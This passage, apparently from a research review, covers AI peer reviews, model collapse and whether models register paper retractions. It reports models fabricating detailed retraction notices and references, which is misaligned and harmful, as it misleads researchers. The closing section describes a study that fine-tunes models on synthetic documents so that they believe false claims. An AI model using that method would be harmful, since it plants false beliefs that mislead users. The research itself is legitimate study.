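The most striking difference is in criticism of clarity. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can follow badly written text that would confuse a person. If so, its reviews leave out something useful, because a reviewer who gets lost in a paper shows the authors where other readers will get lost. On the ICLR 2026 papers, the models also criticized missing comparisons with existing methods more often than people did, and computing costs less often.

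These studies use reviews that researchers generated for the purpose. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 188,198 reviews that ICLR and NeurIPS received between 2016 and 2025. A classifier labeled each sentence by what it discussed, such as soundness, originality or a summary of the paper. The team then used a detector and a list of words typical of chatbots to identify 15,659 reviews that a model had probably helped write. For comparison, they took the same number of reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, written before ChatGPT existed.

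At ICLR, the assisted reviews gave a larger share of their text to summary and a smaller share to originality and clarity. At NeurIPS, the mix of topics hardly changed. Reviewers who reported the lowest confidence in their own judgement also began to write longer reviews after 2023, with more summary. This fits with people using a chatbot when they don't know the field, though the study can't show that. The study also reports in one passage that assisted ICLR reviews discuss replicability more, and in another that they discuss it less.

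A more serious problem with the comparison is that the review form changed. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, points out that the ICLR 2023 form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, while the 2024 and 2025 forms did not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared assisted reviews with human reviews written on a form that required comments on novelty and clarity. This could explain much of the apparent drop in both at ICLR. The form may also have widened the gap in comments on clarity in Zhu's experiment, where the human reviews came from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. But that gap was far larger, and the form alone can't explain the low share of such comments.

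Machine reviews can be specific. Human reviewers refer to a figure, table, section or equation 2.26 times per review on average, according to *PRAIB*. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports that GPT made such references much more often than people, while Llama rarely made them. Machine reviewers also choose different passages. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), cited by Gusev, found that machine reviewers took more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from appendices rose from 11.3% for the 2026 conference to 27.6% for 2027. One possible reason for the difference is that a model usually receives the whole file, including the appendix, which a busy person may never open.

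### Errors in fluent reviews

A precise reference doesn't help if the review misreads the passage. Duan and Li (2026) present *TADDLE*, a system for detecting poor machine-written reviews. They argue that a person who hasn't read the paper usually writes something short and evasive, whereas a model that has misread it writes a long, orderly review full of specific claims. For example, the model may complain that a method does not extend to problems with several categories, even though the appendix has a section on that.

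Duan and Li had four models review 50 ICLR 2025 papers on which the human reviewers had strongly disagreed. Eighteen experts checked the 1,800 reviews for six kinds of defect. The table gives the results for the 1,170 reviews used for training and testing. The last column shows how closely two experts agreed on a smaller set, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Defect | What it means | Share of reviews | Expert agreement |
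|---|---|---|---|
| Information error | Misreads a figure, formula or experiment | 31.7% | 0.38 |
| Unsubstantiated claim | Points to specific content but gives no real support | 28.3% | 0.70 |
| Unprofessional or hostile | Belittles the work | 10.8% | 0.94 |
| Bias | Applies a personal preference or double standard | 9.3% | 0.55 |
| Lack of constructiveness | Suggests no way to fix the problem | 8.3% | −0.03 |
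| Carelessness | Overlooks content that answers the complaint | 7.7% | 0.19 |

These rates don't measure how often the defects occur naturally, because Duan and Li asked for them. Each model wrote nine reviews of every paper, six of them with an instruction to show one of the six defects. The experts still found no defect in half of the reviews, so the models often failed to produce the defect requested.

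Only about 11% of the reviews came from models instructed to misread the paper, but almost 32% contained an information error. Even if every review in that 11% had one, about two thirds of the reviews with information errors came from models with other instructions. Some of those instructions, such as being careless, would also encourage misreading, and the 32% is itself uncertain because the experts' agreement on this defect was only fair. Still, it looks as though models misread papers without much encouragement, whereas they seldom became hostile unless told to.

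### How far reviewers of one paper disagree

Editors ask several people to review a paper because different people notice different problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tests whether this is also true of AI models, using papers from Nature and related journals. The researchers paired each point in one review with each point in another review of the same paper. The two points made a similar criticism in 3.4% of pairs when two people had written the reviews, and in 20.9% when two different AI models had. The rate for two models was also higher than the 13.5% for pairs of points within a single model's review.

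*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found less diversity among AI reviews and calls this a "hivemind effect". The effect appeared both in the real ICLR 2026 data and in new reviews generated for 60 of the papers. Comparing whole reviews can exaggerate it, though, because two texts in the same chatbot style look alike even if they criticize different things.

Gusev deals with this by comparing individual criticisms. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems in each review and grouped those that were the same. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one review contains six problems, another contains eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%.

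Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews listed about as many problems as before, but the number of new problems a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. When Gusev compared reviews of the same paper in those two years, pairs that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. In journals the gap was 5.4 percentage points. Style explains little of this, because overlap rose by less than one percentage point when Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of old human reviews while keeping their criticisms.

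The comparison within papers is better evidence than the year-to-year rise, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Undetected AI use is one possible reason. Another is that the 2027 form added a request for "critical" weaknesses, which may have led people to name the same main problems. Language models did nearly all the work in this study, including the grouping, which Gusev checked against other models but not against human labels.

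There is also some evidence that AI reviewers differ from one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewing systems on papers with planted mistakes. The correlations between the mistakes that different systems caught were only 0.2 to 0.54. This is compatible with the evidence of agreement, since models seem to agree on a paper's main weaknesses when they write an ordinary review, but vary in which small errors they catch when there are many to find.

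### How rare cases disappear

If machine reviews are less varied than human ones, a model that trains on them may become less varied still. Researchers call the general problem model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to it with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in Nature. It works like this:

1. A model trains on human text, in which some things are rare.
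2. The model generates new text. Because the amount is finite, some rare things appear less often than they should, and a few don't appear at all.
3. A second model trains on that output. It has no examples of anything that is missing.
4. The second model generates text for a third, and more rare things drop out.

*Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, distinguishes early collapse, in which models lose the rare cases, from late collapse, in which their output shrinks to a narrow range. *SynthSentry* (2026) adds that, according to the theory, collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of making every rare case slightly rarer.

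Suppose that 2% of reviewers object that a type of experiment lacks a control for contamination. A model trains on 100 human reviews, two of which raise the objection, and learns the 2% rate perfectly. It then writes 100 reviews, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 raises the objection is 0.98^100, or about 13%. One possible run looks like this:

| Round | Reviews with the objection | Chance that the next round has none |
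|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2 of 100 | 13% |
| 1 | 3 of 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 of 100 | 37% |
| 3 | 1 of 100 | 37% |
| 4 | 0 of 100 | 100% |

After round 4 the objection can't return, because no later model is trained on an example of it. If the experiment were repeated many times, the objection would be gone by round 5 in slightly more than half of the runs, and by round 10 in about 70%. It disappears by chance, since none of the models is biased against it. In about one run in 50, chance has the opposite effect and the objection eventually spreads to every review.

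*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this process as a random walk. If every round uses the same amount of data, the losses build up and can't be reversed, but growing samples or fresh human data can prevent them. ICLR 2026 had 75,800 reviews, so an objection raised in 2% of them would appear about 1,500 times. With a sample that large, chance alone would take an enormous number of rounds to remove the objection.

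Bias would remove the objection much faster than chance. If each model raised it only half as often as its training data did, the number of reviews raising it would fall from 1,500 to less than one after 11 rounds. The halving is an assumption, but some bias of this kind is plausible. Gusev cites earlier work that found models' outputs to be narrower than their training data, and the narrow range of review scores also suggests this.

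### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the example, each round of machine reviews replaces the previous round, so no human reviews remain after the first. Shumailov and colleagues mainly studied this kind of replacement. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people don't delete the old internet when they publish new text. The researchers kept the human data and added each model's output to it. According to *Context Collapse*, they proved that this limits how far the models can drift, and confirmed it on language models and image generators.

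The same 100 reviews show why adding helps. Let *V* be the variance, a measure of random variation, that one round of replacement adds to the objection's share. After *t* rounds,

replacing: variance ≈ *t* × *V* (while the objection is still rare)

adding: variance ≤ (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) × *V* < 0.65 × *V*

The fractions shrink because each new batch of 100 joins a larger pool and moves the average less. Adding batches forever therefore causes less random drift than a single round of replacement. The two human reviews with the objection also stay in the pool.

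Adding gives less protection against bias. If each model again halves the rate at which the objection appears, nine rounds of replacement cut it from 2% to 0.004%. Nine rounds of adding cut it to 0.7%, a loss of almost two thirds.

The 2024 experiments don't really contradict each other, since they tested different conditions. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) notes that they also used different measures: Shumailov's group used perplexity and Gerstgrasser's used test loss. Both measure how well a model predicts text, and neither directly shows which ideas have gone missing.

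Part of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means, which is the subject of *Position* (2025). *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Researchers have used "collapse" both for this and for the very different case of a model that produces nonsense.

Later studies use more realistic mixtures of human and machine-written text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds a fixed amount of new human text to the machine-written text each round and counts the rounds until performance drops below a set level. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* studies training data in which nobody knows which texts are human-written.

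Scientific criticism has features of both cases. Old reviews stay on OpenReview, so the total pool grows, as in Gerstgrasser's experiments. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on a fixed number of recent reviews replaces older human reviews with newer, partly machine-written ones. Machine-written letters can similarly displace human ones in journals with limited room for letters. A paper that first appears in 2026 also has no older human criticism, so whatever machines write about it takes the place of what people would have written.

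### Training a reviewer on another reviewer's output

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this question in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then used it to review ICLR 2024 papers. Next, they trained four successors on the same number of 2024 reviews each, of which the first model had written 0%, 33%, 66% or 100%. Each successor then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of them used in any training.

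To compare the reviews, Ho and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

| Machine-written share of training reviews | Distance between reviews of one paper | Spread of reviews across papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Reviews of the same paper became 11% more alike, and reviews of different papers became 5% less varied. For one paper on video generation, the review from the successor model trained only on official reviews listed four weaknesses, including a missing comparison with a named rival system. The review from the successor trained only on machine reviews repeatedly described the results as not convincing.

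Low scores became rarer too. The successor trained on no machine reviews gave a 3 in 20.1% of its reviews. This share fell to 8.9% with 33% machine reviews and was 11.2% with 100%. Most of the damage to the scores came with the first third of machine text, and adding more did not make them steadily worse. Where an official reviewer had given a 3, the share of machine scores that were also 3 fell from 36.0% with no machine reviews in training to 21.8% with only machine reviews, while the share of 5s and 6s rose from 54.7% to 68.5%.

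In a second round, the researchers took the successor that had trained on 33% machine reviews and trained it again, this time only on official ones. Its reviews of each paper were then about as varied as those of a model that hadn't trained on machine reviews in the first round. But when the second round also included machine reviews, models that had trained on them earlier wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3% to 8% closer together than those from models that hadn't.

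The experiment holds the number of reviews fixed, so it tests replacement and may overstate the effect when machine reviews join a growing pool. It also covers only one small model and one conference, and the embeddings may partly reflect style. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity doesn't necessarily mean better reviews.

### Does dissent disappear?

The fall in low scores is the closest thing to direct evidence that training on machine reviews suppresses dissent. But scores are an imperfect measure of dissent, because a model could give a 6 and still mention a missing control, or give a 3 for a trivial reason.

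No published experiment appears to have tracked minority objections through successive rounds of training. General studies of model collapse measure predictive performance or variety of wording, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures social bias in made-up biographies. Ho and colleagues leave the question of whether valid criticism is suppressed to future work. The claim that dissent disappears is therefore inferred from the general loss of rare cases.

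That inference is open to doubt because the models in the 100-review example only copy frequencies, so a lost objection never returns. A real reviewing model also processes the paper. If it was trained on textbooks that explain why contamination matters, it can point out a missing control even if no review in its training data mentioned one. Different AI systems may also lose different objections, as the results on planted mistakes suggest, and people still write reviews.

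Reading the paper did not prevent convergence in Ho's experiment, however, and many objections are hard to work out from a paper alone. A reviewer may know that a reagent is unreliable because it once ruined her experiment. Such objections are also rare. If 2% of qualified reviewers would raise a particular objection and a paper has four reviewers, the chance that at least one raises it is about 8%. Even before any model trains on the reviews, that chance falls to about 4% if two of the four are written by a chatbot that never raises the objection.

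Some objections are rare because they are wrong, and losing them does no harm. In Gusev's data, the number of different problems that three ICLR reviewers raised between them fell from 19.9 to 19.0 in a year. Nobody has checked how many of the missing problems were real.

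## Do models learn that a retracted paper has been retracted?

Models that can't search the web usually fail to recognise that a paper has been retracted, even if it is famous. In the main test, three models identified between 12% and 18% of retracted papers. Retraction is the clearest test of whether models learn from corrections, because it is official, has a date and applies to one paper. A researcher can ask a model whether a paper has been retracted and know the right answer, whereas scientists may argue for years about whether an experiment needed another control.

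### A test on 161 retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that anyone can download and run offline: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. To give them the best chance of recognising the retractions, he used the 161 retracted papers that had drawn the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

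Each model was given a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said. GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 papers (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%).

Even the correct answers usually came with poor explanations. The models often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. Gemma, for example, correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted, but attributed the retraction to data fabrication and problems with reproducibility. The passages Thelwall quotes from the official notice question the data and state that the paper misdescribed where its materials came from and how the researchers took and processed their measurements, but they don't mention fabrication.

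For comparison, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. The papers came from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI, in fields from chemistry to the humanities. He ran the test once with full texts and once with only titles and abstracts. Each run produced about 49,000 usable answers, roughly half the number of queries. The models falsely reported a retraction 55 times with the full texts (about 0.1% of usable answers) and 28 times with the titles and abstracts (about 0.06%).

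Given titles and abstracts, the three models together answered "retracted" for 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the others, or about 260 times as often. Even so, retracted papers are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct answers. The MDPI set accidentally included three retracted papers. In the full-text run, the models reported 63 retractions, of which 8 were correct answers about those three papers and 55 were false.

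All three papers had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised them as retracted in 8 of 9 attempts. The models can therefore usually read the label when it is shown to them. The 161 famous papers were used to test whether the models had already learned about the retractions.

### What the models' agreement suggests

The models recognised few papers, but they tended to recognise the same ones. All three recognised the same 14 of the 161 papers. If each had recognised papers at random at its own rate, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (0.18 × 0.16 × 0.12 × 161).

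| Models that called the paper retracted | Papers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Exactly two | 9 | 9.3 |
| Exactly one | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

Thelwall concludes that the answers reflect something the models learned in training, since their training data probably overlap. This is reasonable, but the models may not have learned about the retractions themselves. A model trained on many attacks on a disputed treatment could guess that a paper promoting it was retracted, and three models with similar training data would make the same guess. The MDPI papers can't rule this out because most of them are ordinary research. A better comparison would be famous, disputed papers that no journal has retracted.

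Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study that came closer to that comparison. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt.

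On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. This suggests that the chatbots had learned something about Boldt's reputation and applied it to individual papers. His intact papers might also resemble his retracted ones in topic, so his name may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a model can correctly call a paper retracted without having learned that the paper was retracted.

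The prompt may also have encouraged false alarms, because asking which papers on the list were retracted implies that some were. Thelwall instead asked about one paper at a time.

### An invented notice and "clear errors"

When the models falsely reported a retraction, they often made up a detailed notice for it. In one such notice, for a sound paper in the MDPI journal *Fractal and Fractional*, everything was false except the paper's title. The notice named a different journal, *Advances in Applied Mathematics and Mechanics*, and gave a DOI ending in "xxxx". It alleged that the paper copied text, equations and figures from earlier work, and cited three articles by journal, volume and page. It also said that an independent review had found mathematical inconsistencies. It invoked the COPE guidelines and closed with the editor-in-chief's title.

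The model had clearly learned how editors write retraction notices. The prompt also encouraged the invention because it included a request for a copy of the notice if the paper was retracted. A model that had wrongly answered yes then had to make one up.

Thelwall considered whether the models might be calling papers retracted because they had detected serious mistakes. He gave the models the full MDPI papers again and asked whether each contained any "clear errors" in its research methods. He instructed them to leave out anything they were unsure about.

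Gemma reported clear errors in 99% of the papers and GPT OSS in 89%. DeepSeek gave a usable answer for about three quarters of the papers and reported clear errors in 80% of those. The rate depended more on the model than on the journal. In *Humanities*, the journal with the fewest reported errors, GPT OSS and DeepSeek each reported them in 58% of papers, but Gemma reported them in 97%.

Thelwall then checked a small sample of these reports by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" written instead of "decreasing". Among the 30 papers he checked, he found only two with a plausible methodological problem, and both problems were too complex for him to be sure. The check was informal, and Thelwall doesn't break down the other 28 papers, but his results don't support the idea that nearly every paper had a clear error.

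The models reported errors in most papers but retractions in only about 0.1%, so finding an error can't be their usual reason for reporting a retraction. The few papers they wrongly called retracted might still have contained unusually serious errors, though Thelwall thinks this unlikely. The test also shows that a model can't use its own error reports to work out which papers deserve retraction, because a warning that applies to 99% of papers hardly distinguishes the bad ones.

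### Asking ChatGPT without mentioning retraction

In an earlier, less direct test, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*) asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or subject to other concerns. The 161 papers in the later test came from these 217. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, through a programming interface. It saw only titles and abstracts, and scored each paper on the UK's scale for assessing university research, where 3* means internationally excellent and 4* means world leading.

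The researchers requested 30 reports on each paper, 6,510 in all. None mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Some mentioned errors, but never the ones that had led to the retraction or correction. The average score was between 3* and 4* for 73% of the papers.

Another 27 papers scored below 2.5*, and the researchers read all the reports on them. The model mostly criticised these papers as weak or unoriginal. In five cases it described the topic as controversial, for example hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Nothing in the reports shows that knowledge of a retraction lowered these scores, though it might have done so without appearing in the text.

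Two further papers provided a partial control because the researchers had mistakenly submitted the retraction notice in place of the abstract. These scored 1.01* and 1.13*, far below the rest. The model may have scored them low because the notices said the papers were retracted, or because the notices didn't describe any methods or results it could rate highly.

GPT-4o mini might also have learned of some retractions but not mentioned them because it wasn't asked. Its training cutoff can explain only a few omissions, since just eight of the 217 papers first drew serious concerns after that date. In the 2026 study, researchers asked about retraction directly to find out whether a model lacked the information or just didn't mention it.

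Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the 610 answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and only seven described it as false. The endorsed claims included one that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species, although the only fossil of that species was a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

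A retraction withdraws the evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true and other studies may support it, so two thirds isn't an error rate. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, which helps, but most of the remaining claims were too specialised for them to check. They also didn't ask about claims from sound papers, so we can't tell whether retraction made the model any less likely to agree.

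The model did consistently doubt or reject five claims. Three were about COVID-19, covering ivermectin, face masks and vaccination, while a fourth linked hearing aids to dementia and a fifth was about proteins on white blood cells. The researchers suggest that the model had either been trained on a great deal of text about the COVID-19 topics or been given special safeguards for them. If the amount of text was the cause, a correction may need to appear many times in the training data before it affects a model's answers.

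### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search doesn't need to have learned about a retraction in training because it can look up the paper's status when a user asks, but in practice the results have been mixed.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why.

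| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in a topic overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The requirement of five correct answers is strict, because a tool could fail by recommending the paper without a warning even if it later reported the retraction correctly. The second column can be too lenient, because a tool that never found the paper could not have made the mistake.

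The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which may not take in new retractions regularly. When the researchers repeated each question, the rating changed for about 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of Consensus's.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025, *AI misuse of retracted literature*) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o relied on a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the article gives both numbers). Grok 3 used 69 retracted papers by the article's main count, though another passage gives 53, and it mentioned the retraction in 32 answers. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mostly because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the chatbots called any of 20 sound papers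 retracted.

ChatGPT's result is much better than the 12% to 18% in the offline test. Some of its answers included links, which suggests that it was searching the web. The researchers had found their papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so anyone who looked up one of these papers there would see the label in its title.

A small test by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, shows most clearly why the label matters. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes how tools that search for papers before writing an answer treated a little-known retraction. A journal had retracted the paper in 2021, and the paper had drawn one post on Retraction Watch and one comment on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers.

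OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research tools, which search the open web, found the Retraction Watch post and reported the retraction. Ai2 ScholarQA, which searches academic papers, missed it, although it had flagged a much more famous retraction in Tay's previous test. Tay suspects that it had relied on what later papers wrote about the famous case. Undermind, another academic tool, caught the obscure retraction but missed the famous one. Its database had the word "RETRACTED" only in the obscure paper's title.

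Tay also gave several tools a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across every page and asked for a summary. Google's NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini all summarised the paper without warning that it had been retracted. According to Tay, a model often misses the stamp unless the user asks directly whether the paper was retracted.

The best evidence that better data can help comes from MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). In June 2025, its reporters asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources to its search engine, and in August it cited only 5 of the same papers. The company may have made other changes in that time, but the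 new data are the most likely reason for such a large drop.

The problem still existed in late 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. This is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

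No published study appears to have tested the same model on the same retracted papers with and without web search. The chatbots in these studies often did better than Thelwall's offline models, but they were different models answering different questions about different papers. Search probably explains part of the difference, since Deep Research could find a retraction that had received almost no attention.

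### Why models miss retractions

One likely reason is that many copies of a retracted paper carry no notice. Authors post their papers on preprint servers and personal websites, and these copies often stay online unchanged after a journal retracts the official version. Tay's unmarked PDF had only a small "Check for updates" button that led to the retraction, and a crawler saving the text wouldn't click it. Other websites also keep citing retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) raises the possibility that Wikipedia editors copy references from other pages or from stored PDFs, which would spread citations of retracted papers to new articles.

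A model can also miss a retraction because the page it was trained on was collected before the paper was retracted. When the journal later updates the page, that doesn't change what the model already learned. Timing can't explain the failures on Thelwall's 161 papers, though, because the models' training data extended well past the retractions.

Citations may matter even more than copies, because each one puts the claim into a new document. Wansink's soy paper has 94 citations, 75 of them from before the retraction. The other 19 could have mentioned the retraction, but many researchers don't. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that citations fall after a retraction but don't stop, and that most of the later ones still treat the paper favourably. Schneider, who studies such citations, told The Scientist (*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*) that ChatGPT's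 results did not surprise her, partly because researchers constantly cite retracted work. A model trained to predict scientific text will also learn to cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. How each document affects its output when its training data includes both the paper and the retraction notice is a separate question.

The notice may also be only weakly connected to the paper. Some journals replace the abstract with the notice, while others publish the notice separately with its own DOI, so the two may enter a training corpus as unrelated pages. A separate notice gives the paper's title but may not repeat its abstract, so training on both pages may do little to make a model predict the word "retracted" after the abstract. Publishers also use different labels for withdrawn or disputed papers, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

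Thelwall similarly suggests that a model might have read that a paper was retracted but fail to retrieve this from the title and abstract. The wrong explanations in his test are consistent with this, since a model could have learned of a retraction from discussion elsewhere without learning what the notice said, but it could also have simply guessed that the paper was retracted.

The simplest explanation is the wording of the prompt. Thelwall told the models to answer the question about each paper "from its title and abstract", and many of the negative answers referred only to that text, such as "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted." The instruction may have kept models from using what they had learned about retractions in training, so the 12% to 18% could be an underestimate. Repeating the test without those words would be an easy way to check.

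Three months after their first round, Metze's team gave seven of the 21 chatbots both the original prompt and a shorter one. Some chatbots gave vaguer answers this time, such as calling a paper "worth double-checking". But the change in wording can't fully explain this, because answers also change when the prompt stays the same.

### Removing a retracted claim after training

A developer who learns of a retraction after training could try to make the model forget the paper's claims. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this on 91 papers that were in Dolma, a large open training corpus, and that journals later retracted. They extracted 141 claims and wrote two sets of questions about them in different words, so a model that had really forgotten a claim should fail on both.

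Before the forgetting procedure, a small Olmo 3 model gave exactly correct answers to 88% of the questions in the first set and 85% in the second. These scores don't measure how much it had learned from the retracted papers, because the researchers had used the model's own answers to screen the questions. Many questions were also multiple-choice or true-or-false, which a model can sometimes answer without having read the paper.

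The researchers then trained the model to make the correct answers to the first set less likely, while preserving its answers to other questions. Its score on the first set fell from 88% to 45%, but its score on the second set fell only from 85% to 78%. It had mostly learned to avoid particular questions. Training on the second set instead worked somewhat better, reducing the score on that set to 44% and on the first set to 55%.

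Another method had a stronger effect on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Training on the first set reduced its scores from 85% to 33% on that set and from 76% to 13% on the other. But the model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%, so it lost much more than the retracted claims. Paul and colleagues tested only small models, and larger ones might respond differently. Labenbacher and colleagues consider it more realistic to leave the model as it is and check its answers for retracted papers before users see them.

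## How does a model weigh a claim against its criticism?

When two texts conflict, a model in training tends to absorb the version that more documents repeat in a consistent form, especially if that version fits what the model has already learned. The source of a claim can also matter, but apparently only when earlier training has shown that the source is reliable. The experiments behind these findings used invented claims, invented people and simple mathematics, so applying the findings to real papers and criticism takes some inference.

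### Frequency and consistency

Texts that repeat a scientific claim usually outnumber texts that dispute it, since published critiques are rare.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied how such imbalances affect a model. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of problems the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of the same type. He then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution:

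share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(all the wrong solutions that could have appeared))

A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for correct solutions. Against the consistent false rule, it scored 49%, which is no preference. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against consistent ones. These are still very small models, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

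When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended mostly on how often the false rule appeared. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs. At 80%, it preferred the false solution in 90%.

Ten people who misread a paper will probably misread it in different ways, so their mistakes will resemble Krestnikov's random errors. Ten reviews from similar chatbots are more likely to contain the same mistake, since two AI models make similar points about a paper far more often than two people do. A model trained on those reviews would then learn this consistent error as easily as a correct criticism. Krestnikov didn't test prose arguments, so this is an inference from results on arithmetic.

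### Teaching a model a false claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and more realistic text to test whether training can make a model treat a false claim as knowledge, which would be useful in safety tests. The 24 claims varied in plausibility. One of the more plausible was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A more technical one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and one of the most blatantly false was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

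For each claim, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including academic papers, news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true, even in tasks that don't mention it. One copy of a model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers could then ask it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and see which temperature it assumed. In tests like these, the models usually acted on the claims they had learned, except for some of the blatantly false ones.

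Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a claim, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Very few scientific criticisms will appear in that many documents. But half of the fine-tuning data in these experiments was about a single claim, while in pretraining the documents about one claim are scattered among billions of others, so this range isn't a threshold for pretraining.

The researchers also varied the documents to see what made them effective. They started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the story behind the claim, referred to it only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct strengthened belief substantially, and much more than making them look realistic did.

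With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, the researchers changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Greater variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. A published finding gets this kind of variety because it appears in abstracts, later papers, press releases and textbooks, while a letter that refutes it usually appears once, in one form. The finding may therefore have a larger advantage than a count of documents suggests.

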